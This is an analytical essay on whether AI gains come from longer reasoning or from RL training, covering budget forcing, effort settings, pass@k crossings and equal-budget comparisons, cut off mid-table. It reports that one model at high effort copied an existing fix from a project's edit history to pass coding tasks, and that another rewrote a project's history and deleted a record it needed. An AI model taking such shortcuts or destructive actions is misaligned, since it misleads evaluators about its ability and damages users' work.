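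A reasoning model normally ends its chain of thought by producing a special marker, and then writes its answer. Budget forcing works by adding or removing that marker:

1. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts the marker once the chain reaches a limit, and the model answers with whatever it has.
2. To lengthen the thinking, the software waits until the model produces the marker, deletes it, and adds the word "Wait" to the chain.
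3. The model then predicts what follows "Wait", which is often a second look at its own work.
4. The software can repeat this each time the model tries to stop, up to a chosen number of times.

In one example, the model had to count the letter r in "raspberry". It found two and tried to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, spelled the word out again and found three.

Forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the exam's 30 problems. The score rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but only from 92.6% to 93.0% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the model's attempt to stop two, four and six times, and the AIME score had levelled off by six. Suppressing it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The context window,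 the maximum amount of text a model can read at once, also limits how far forcing can extend the model's thinking.

The same Qwen model scored 26.7% on the exam before it was trained on the 1,000 solutions, so training added 23 points, while forcing added only 7. But the training also taught the model to write long chains of thought, so extra tokens may account for some of the 23 points.

### Effort settings across eight models

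Most users now change a model's thinking through an effort setting. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested that setting in eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Two of their four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, require a single answer. In the other two, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the model works as an agent, running commands on a computer or editing the code of a real software project. For each model and benchmark, they varied the effort and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed.

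Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. Inkling, an open model, gained a net 16 questions on GPQA Diamond when its effort went from low to medium, but five questions it had solved at low effort were wrong in all four attempts at medium. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 76 to 73 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench when its effort went from high to xhigh, losing eight tasks and gaining five.

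Chance explains at least some of these losses. Suppose a model solves a task in 80% of runs at low effort and 85% at high effort. It will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort in 12% of paired runs, even though high effort is better overall. Sun and colleagues could afford only one run per setting on the agentic benchmarks. When they analysed four runs per task on another coding benchmark, tasks were lost at about the rate expected by chance. The study therefore establishes that a single high-effort run may fail a task that a low-effort run would have solved, but not that extra effort made any particular task harder.

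The extra cost is much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the model made 28 calls per task instead of 15, and each call had to process a growing history. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much. Counting only thinking tokens would have missed this increase, because the model replaced thinking with more calls.

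Effort also changed how models solved tasks, and part of the apparent gain from more thinking came from finding the existing answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro supplies each project with its full edit history, which can include the fix that the model has to write. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all seven other models also scored lower at their top settings.

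Models also checked their own work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. More checking does not help if the model checks the wrong thing. GLM-5.2 passed a code repository cleanup task at lower effort but failed it at maximum effort, where it checked more but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record that the grader required.

An effort setting isolates the effect of the token budget less well than budget forcing does, because developers build it in different ways. Alibaba cuts off Qwen3's reasoning at a limit. Kimi K3's developers penalised runs that went over a budget during training, and Inkling's developers trained it with a penalty on every token. At a higher setting, a model may therefore use a different way of working that it learned in training, not just work for longer.

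### Models that profit from long chains and models that do not

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (December 2025) compared eight open models on three AIME exams and GPQA Diamond, generating more than 30 billion tokens. They classed each answer as short or long relative to the model's median length, and used only questions that had produced both short and long answers. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

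| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |

On easy questions, shorter answers were more accurate for every model. On hard questions, R1's shorter answers were still more accurate, but Qwen3-32B's longer answers were twice as accurate as its shorter ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training, because the RL method used for R1 has a known bias related to answer length and Qwen3's developers used a different method. However, a smaller model trained to imitate R1 was more accurate on hard questions when its answers were longer, though only by one percentage point, so the division between the two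 groups of models is not sharp.

Nobody controlled how long the models thought, so these figures do not come from an experiment on length. A chain may be long because the model is stuck, and long chains would then be less accurate even if every extra token helped. R1's results therefore can't show that thinking longer reduced its accuracy. The Qwen3-32B result on hard questions is stronger evidence, since getting stuck should have the opposite effect on its numbers.

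The same study found that how a model uses its tokens can matter more than how many it uses. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends them side by side. With Qwen3-235B-Instruct, it used about 33,000 tokens per question and solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems. A majority vote among eight separate answers used about 36,000 tokens per question and solved 83%. For most of the models, keeping more partial answers in beam search lowered accuracy.

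### When more thinking lowers the score

Extra effort sometimes lowers scores too much or too consistently to dismiss as chance. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical systems from images, gave two models the same 200 questions at low and high effort. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in a loaded material, though each of these topics had only ten questions. One explanation in the paper is that extra effort directs a model to more details of an image without making it read them correctly, and the misreadings then affect later steps.

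More thinking can also lead a model to act less. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested six models at default and high effort. Five improved overall, by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7. On tasks that required taking the initiative, its success rate fell from 52% to 27%. It wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls on these tasks instead of 89. All six models got worse at handling conflict, where results worsened on 46 tasks and improved on 20. According to the paper, the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance is 0.002.

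Longer thinking can also lower a score by filling the context window before the model finishes. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), where agents work on large company databases, every GPT-6 and Claude model improved with each increase in effort, and the step from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 21.1 at low effort to 26.3 at medium, then fell to 24.4. The drop is within the margin of error, but all 65 runs that filled their context window came from that model, whose window is shorter than the others'.

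Longer reasoning can also amplify errors and lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues summarise 2025 experiments by Gema and others that found this effect on problems with deliberate traps, such as counting tasks that include irrelevant details.

### Picking stocks

All the tests so far have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) uses a task where even a good decision often turns out badly. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, three models ranked 100 large American stocks by expected return over the next five sessions. A fixed rule bought the top ten and bet against the bottom ten, and trading costs were subtracted from the returns. The models received numerical data, news articles, or news articles with the company names removed. Across all settings and repeats, the models made 808,800 predictions.

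The main comparison raised each model's reasoning from none, or the nearest available setting, to low. Net returns did not reliably improve in any of the nine tests, which covered three models and three kinds of input. The largest estimated gain was about 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to +20. In one repeated test, on 48 of the dates and with names removed from the news, low-effort reasoning reduced DeepSeek-Flash's returns by about 9 basis points a day, with an interval from −16 to −2. The model's maximum setting did not beat no reasoning either.

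Returns come one day at a time, so the study's 808,800 predictions yield only 241 paired observations, and its statistical power is lower than the number of predictions suggests. Chen and Wang set a quarter of a basis point a day as the smallest gain worth having, but even their most precise test could not distinguish a gain of 4 basis points from zero. They say that they found no reliable benefit but did not show that the benefit is zero.

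The models also used very different numbers of reasoning tokens. The reported totals work out to only about 90 per task for GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, with 25 stocks in each task, so that setting hardly tests the effect of thinking longer. DeepSeek-Flash averaged about 22,000 tokens per task over its three reasoning levels, so its results are more informative. They suggest that when the available information barely predicts the outcome, a model can think at length and change its choices without improving them.

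*Quant-Arena* (2026), which has agents design trading strategies, found a similar irregularity. Six of nine models scored best at a setting below their highest. Scores moved in jumps, depending on which strategy a model happened to choose. For example, at its two highest settings the model Astra added a rule that kept it out of the market on most days, and its score rose from about 44 to 51.

### Compute beyond the amount used in training

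Whether a curve keeps rising may depend on what Tillman calls compute extrapolation, a model's ability to keep improving when it thinks for longer than it did during RL. Without this ability, a model whose chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens during RL would gain nothing from a million.

He defines the training amount, N, so that tasks that each used N or less compute account for 99% of all the compute spent in the training run. A method shows compute extrapolation if performance continues to rise when a task gets more than N. The 99% threshold is meant to keep a single unusually long training task from changing the verdict.

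Two numbers describe how well it extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it has used 20 times N, its ceiling is 20. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier curve would predict. Let f be a curve fitted to the model's performance at budgets below N. The slope at a larger budget C is the number p for which

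f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

equals the performance actually measured at C. For example, suppose a model gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute and scores 50% at N. The fitted curve predicts 60% at 10 times N. If the model really scores 60%, the slope is 1. If it scores 55%, the slope is 0.5, and if it stays at 50%, the slope is 0.

Tillman, writing in November 2026, thinks that the gains of o1 and R1 ended at about the amount of thinking used in training, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the preceding year, perhaps only in some fields. The older results above fit this dating. The s1 model's curve flattened after a handful of forced continuations, and R1's long answers to hard questions were no better than its short ones. A July 2026 note on metrics by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives some support for his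 view of newer models. METR sees reason to believe that new models typically make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

This evidence is suggestive, but none of it measures extrapolation as Tillman defines it. Developers rarely publish how much compute their training tasks used, so outsiders do not know N. A GPT-6 model that improves at extra-high effort on *Argo-Bench* may have trained on tasks of that length. *UniT* (2026), which applies budget forcing to image generation, is a rare case with published numbers. Its model trained on examples that averaged 3.6 rounds of drawing and revising, then averaged 4.7 rounds when tested. But many of the training examples could have been longer than average, so even this result may not show extrapolation.

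### When extra tokens buy performance

The clearest gains come on tasks that need many dependent steps, as the theory of written steps would predict. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 puzzles in which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome, and the model had to identify the pair from a record of trials. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy dropped to chance or zero almost as soon as the number of variables grew. When it could write out its reasoning, it did much better and struggled only with the hardest logical rules.

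On longer tasks, results depend heavily on whether the model, or something outside it, can recognise progress. Generating more GPT-4o programs for ARC-AGI improved results because the puzzles came with examples to test the programs on. Sun and colleagues got a similar benefit by running each task at the lowest effort and repeating it at the highest only if a checker rejected the first result. This raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% at fixed highest effort to 88.6%, at 17% lower cost. The strategy allows a second attempt, so it should do at least as well as a single run at the highest effort. The saving is more notable, but it disappears without a reliable checker. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than random choice.

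A checker helps most when it gives results during the work, because the model then has new information to think about. A model that ranks stocks learns nothing by rereading the same figures. Similarly, Tillman expects high ceilings to come first in mathematics and cybersecurity because partial progress there is easy to recognise. The model must also be able to use a long run, which requires suitable training and a large enough context window.

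So statement 1 holds for many models and tasks, but a rising curve for one model does not explain its lead over another. Effort settings can create or hide a gap. In *Quant-Arena*, changing the effort moved one model's score by as much as 14.5 points, while the scores of the nine models at their highest settings spanned 18.8 points. To measure how much of a gap comes from tokens, a tester needs curves for both models, as in the budget sweeps of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

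Suppose a newer model's score rises from 40% to 70% when its token budget grows tenfold. If we tested only that model, we would attribute all 30 points to the extra tokens. If its predecessor's score rises from 40% to 45% over the same range of budgets, 25 of those points depended on something the older model lacked, probably training that made the extra tokens useful. If the predecessor's score also rises to 70%, none of the gain depended on anything new in the newer model. We couldn't tell these two cases apart by testing only the newer model.

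## How much of a reasoning model's gain comes from training and how much from longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much of an early reasoning model's gain over a chat model came from longer answers. The public data he used contain a capability curve for the reasoning model but only a single score for the chat model. He concluded that most of the gain came from longer answers, which would make statement 2 true of that pair.

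### Ord's division

The newer model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. The older one was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model that Ord assumed Anthropic had used as its starting point. The scores came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Ord's method has three steps:

1. Plot Claude 3.7's scores at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and draw a straight line through them.
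2. Find the height of the line at the length of Claude 3.5's answers. The distance from Claude 3.5's actual score up to the line is the gain from training at equal length.
3. Credit the rest of the rise, along the line to Claude 3.7's longest answers, to the extra tokens.

The table gives his results in percentage points. MATH level 5 is the hardest tier of a set of high school competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME.

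| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Total gain | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 28/34 = 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 15/24 = 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 45/49 = 92% |

The longest answers on MATH level 5 were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5's, and those on GPQA Diamond were more than 10 times as long. The 92% share is the least certain, because the scores are near one end of the scale, where a straight line fits poorly. Ord says training's share remains substantially smaller whichever S-shaped curve one fits instead.

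### The compute-equivalent gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already compared the same two models and found a roughly even split. They used a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer model's score.

The gain was estimated from an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, fitted to a family of models whose training compute is known. The compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, divided by the older model's training compute, gives the gain. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1, whereas the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the older ones. For the Claude pair, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

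Claude 3.7 can run with its thinking switched off, which let Ho and Berg divide the gain into two steps. They credited training for the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without thinking, and test-time compute for the further gain from turning thinking on. The two gains multiply, so a tenfold total gain would be split evenly if each step contributed a factor of about 3.2.

Ho and Berg's calculation differs from Ord's mainly because Claude 3.7 still reasons in its visible reply when thinking is off. In that mode, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 (Ord puts it at about twice). Ho and Berg count the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from training, while Ord counts it as a gain from longer answers. On MATH level 5, Ord's line rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in length, so doubling the length is worth about 6 points and tripling it about 9. Counting those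 points as training raises training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which removes at least half of the disagreement. Much of the rest probably comes from the units, since a percentage point does not correspond to a fixed multiple of compute.

### What the division depends on

Outsiders do not know whether Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added. Ho and Berg thought it plausible because Anthropic described the version without thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, some of the points attributed to training would come from those improvements, and Ord notes that RL's share would then be even smaller. But a better underlying model might also have made the long chains of thought more productive, in which case some of the points attributed to longer answers would depend on it too.

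The result also depends on whether training or answer length is changed first. Ord in effect trains the model first, at the old answer length, and then lengthens its answers. One could just as well lengthen the old model's answers first and then train it. Nobody has published what Claude 3.5 would have scored with answers 30 times as long, so the table below uses three invented values for that score on MATH level 5.

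| Claude 3.5's gain from answers 30 times as long | Credit to longer answers | Credit to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 100% |
| 10 points | 29% | 71% |
| 28 points | 82% | 18% |

The two orders agree only in the last row, where the older model gains as much from longer answers as the newer one. That is unlikely because, as Ord stresses, RL is what teaches a model to use a long chain of thought. His 82% is best read as the share of the improvement that users have to pay for again with every question. The share that would have appeared without reasoning training could be far smaller, and it cannot be calculated from one curve and one point. So statement 3 remains unsettled for this pair even if statement 2 is true.

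In his follow-up, *How well does RL scale* (October 2025), Ord asked what more RL would add after that first step. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the thinking. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few points. Epoch AI also cites a study in which one RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another.

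A reader of the follow-up objected that comparing slopes misses the purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which the thinking curve flattens. He asked whether the pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4, given 100 times the test-time compute, could match the finished model. Ord agreed that RL makes longer chains usable, and said his point was about who pays for them. Epoch AI also accepts that RL lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of test-time compute, mostly because they can now make good use of longer outputs. If that is right, statement 3 is false for those tasks, even though the models need longer answers to do them.

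### Training later models on costly reasoning

Gains that first require long answers may later be trained into a model. Willison (2025) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued in January 2025 that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 finds a correct answer after a long search, its developer can cut the dead ends from the chain of thought and train the next model on what remains. That model may then reach similar answers with fewer tokens. A comparison at equal length would credit the improvement to training, although it originated in the earlier model's test-time compute. Ord's division therefore describes a single point in time, because this process keeps turning gains from longer answers into gains from training.

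Imitating a stronger model's reasoning certainly works. The s1 model learned to reason at length from only 1,000 worked solutions. It is harder to tell how much of the recent fall in token use comes from training on earlier models' reasoning. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. Better pretraining or a larger model could explain part of the reduction in tokens. Epoch AI also warns that models trained by imitation tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Training this way also depends on recognising which long answers are correct.

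### Base models with many attempts

If RL mainly makes existing ability easier to reach, a model without RL should be able to catch up by making more attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The mathematics tests compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Both received the same prompts and were allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

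The RL-trained models scored clearly higher with one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. One 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The study found similar crossings in programming and in problems with images, where the starting models had already had some further training. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On AIME, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their RL-trained versions could.

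Yue and colleagues concluded that these RL-trained models' reasoning stayed within the bounds of the base model. As further evidence, they measured how well the base model could predict the RL-trained model's answers to two AIME problems. The answers looked like ones the base model tends to write. But this measure averages over all the tokens of an answer, so an answer that restates the question and spells out routine algebra can look predictable even if its one decisive step is not.

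By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's chains of thought scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe therefore applies to RL on a model's own attempts, and a model can go beyond it by learning from a stronger one.

### What a crossing does and does not show

The curves can cross even if RL raises the success rate on most problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a hard problem on which RL cuts a model's success rate from 1% to 0.01%. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds then falls from 92% to 2.5%. The drop is less than one percentage point with one attempt but about 90 points with 256, so a few such problems can outweigh many improved ones when the model gets many attempts.

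Lucky guesses could also lift the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind rare successes. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound chain. On AIME, five out of six did, leaving aside one unclear case. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance. Guessing probably inflates the curves somewhat, but it doesn't explain why they cross.

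Even a genuine crossing supports only a limited form of statement 3. The base model reaches the answer if someone runs hundreds of attempts and can recognise the right one. Pass@k also counts attempts equally, regardless of their length. In one pair of models described below, RL roughly doubled the length of answers, so 256 attempts by the base model take about 128 times as many tokens as one attempt by the RL-trained model.

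### Longer RL training and stricter tests

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that RL runs had been too short. ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, received much longer RL training than usual. Yang retested it along with other public models, requiring statistical evidence that each one beat its starting model at some small number of attempts and lost to it at some larger number. Curves that crossed on a chart often failed this test. At limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt, only one of nine models passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models.

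The token limit could create or hide a crossing. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the attempts by one starting model but 12.2% of those by its RL-trained version, DeepScaleR, and the curves did not cross. They visibly crossed at 16,000 tokens, and the crossing had statistical support at 32,000. Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and gave four models 32,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows each model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

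| RL-trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Statistically supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Longer training gave ProRL the largest gain on the first attempt, but it still showed a loss when allowed more attempts. The larger models showed no clear loss, but their training recipes also differed, so size may not be the reason. All four started from models that had learned to write long chains of thought by imitating R1, so these comparisons measure what RL adds to a model that already reasons at length.

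The losses in the smaller models came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these, RL had led the model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. For example, ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 and the other in none. The trained model still failed most problems of this kind when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to continue from. But on average, RL improved results on the hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to borderline problems, on which the few attempts sampled in training can lead a model to settle on the wrong answer.

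Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a general explanation for such trade-offs. Suppose that strategy A is the only way to solve 70% of problems, strategy B is the only way to solve the rest, and a model picks each strategy half the time. It solves 50% of problems on the first attempt. If RL makes it pick A 95% of the time, that rises to 68%. But with ten attempts, the trained model solves 82% of the problems and the original solves nearly all of them. Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any first-attempt gain lowers success on at least one problem. This loss can disappear if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed success rate, so it cannot show whether real RL produces new strategies or improves old ones.

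An average curve can hide new abilities as well as losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made a fair number of them solvable, but as training went on, the model stopped being able to solve other problems, which increasingly offset the gain. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems and failed them by chance. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. It would then have a 23% chance of solving the problem in a second batch of 256, without any RL.

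### Better sampling from the untrained model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get one good answer out of a base model without a checker or further training. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power and sampled in proportion to the results, which they call sampling from the power distribution. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. If RL mostly shifts probability towards answers the base model already favours, this method should have a similar effect.

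The usual way to make a model prefer likely text is to sharpen its choice of each token, but this can steer it away from the most likely complete answer. Suppose the first word "a" leads to one answer with a probability of 40%, and "b" leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. Sharpening the choice of the first word favours "b", because its answers total 60%. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete answer to a power. With a power of 2, "a" has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "b" has 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling favours "a".

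Listing every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeatedly rewriting a draft. The software picks a random position in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this method nearly matched a model trained with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, and it beat that model on a programming test. The method avoids the computation of RL training but requires much more computation for every answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) later reduced this added computation and cut the delay more than tenfold.

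The method helped less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on newer base models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It added 2 to 4 points on the 500 competition problems, but the RL-trained models still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. On AIME it gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and for one base model the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Favoring the likeliest text apparently works well on moderately hard problems but poorly when the model must search for a long time.

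It is also unclear how much of the original gain came from the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that existing samplers do not reproduce that distribution faithfully. It added a small component to follow the distribution more closely, and modest training of this component increased pass@k. The paper interprets this as revealing ability that the model already had and that simpler ways of selecting answers can also reach. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to imitate its own power-sampled answers. This moves the computation for sampling into a single round of training, which makes it a small-scale version of the recycling that Gwern described.

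### A few decisions that change the whole answer

To locate RL's contribution, Zhang and colleagues generated each answer with both a base model and its RL-trained version. At each step, they compared the two models' preferred next tokens. If the tokens matched, the base model continued as usual. If they differed, which happened for about 4% of tokens, the RL-trained model's choice was used.

On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% on the first attempt, the RL-trained model solved 19.3%, and the two models combined solved 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the RL-trained model's later choices, so their timing and context evidently matter. The 4% does not measure how much RL taught the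 model, because the RL-trained model had to read the whole text to make each choice.

The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the average answer length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504. Ord's method would attribute part of this gain to length, but Zhang and colleagues changed only which model chose a few of the tokens. Training and length are hard to separate here because the better choices also made the base model's answers longer.

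### What RL needs to build on

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates ability depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL can make them reliable. If it has all the necessary skills but almost never combines them, RL may teach the combination, if training attempts succeed often enough to earn a reward. If skills are missing, the model probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, RL failed when no training attempt contained a complete solution, even if the model could do every part of the task. Large gains became possible when the models were given a modest number of worked examples of combining the skills before RL.

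*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same pattern in chains of small algebra problems. A model learned through RL to solve chains of three to five parts after seeing examples with two parts, but did not improve at all without those examples. Yuan and others had earlier found that RL could teach an unseen combination of known skills. Qu's account could reconcile these results if Yuan's models sometimes produced the combination by chance. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL helped most when pretraining had included a few fairly hard problems. In that case, RL raised pass@128 on still harder problems by more than 22 points, a gain the base model would not easily match even with many more attempts.

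Training may add more new ability on tasks that require tools, because repeated short attempts cannot replace a sequence of actions. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use the result in a second search. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter chat model and its RL-trained version 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching. The two models were about equal with one attempt, but the RL-trained model took the lead as attempts increased, and after 64 it had solved 81 questions to the chat model's 77. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

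That difference consists of five questions gained and one lost, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Adding 100 questions that needed two independent searches makes it ten gained and two lost, and a split that uneven or more so would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The result is a plausible exception to the crossings that Yue and colleagues found, but it rests on very few questions and one small model.

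## Successive models compared at equal budgets

The most direct test of statements 2 and 3 is to run successive models over the same range of token budgets. If the newer model leads at every shared budget, a larger budget cannot explain its lead, and statement 2 is false for that pair. If the older model's score levels off below the newer model's as the budget grows, statement 3 is false too, at least for that way of using the tokens.

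### Six models in one scaffold

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares successive models at equal budgets. Its main experiment covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold at high effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

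Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. Feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only that the scaffold had saved it in the other. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier turns so that the run could continue past the context window limit. A second model stopped runs that kept submitting the same answer.

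The budgets went far beyond what most evaluators allow. The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to the largest tested.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
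| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, with up to 50 million tokens each. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens.

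Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. Most of that improvement comes at budgets evaluators already use.

### The gap at low, middle and high budgets

McFadyen and colleagues summarised each capability curve with three numbers: the budget at which the model first passed 5% success, the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens after that, and the score at the largest budget. They then calculated the rank correlation between each number and release date, which is 1 if the number rises with every later release and 0 if there is no relation. Six models make 15 pairs, so a correlation of 0.87 means the later model scored higher in 14 of them.

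| Benchmark | Gain per tenfold increase | Score at largest budget |
|---|---|---|
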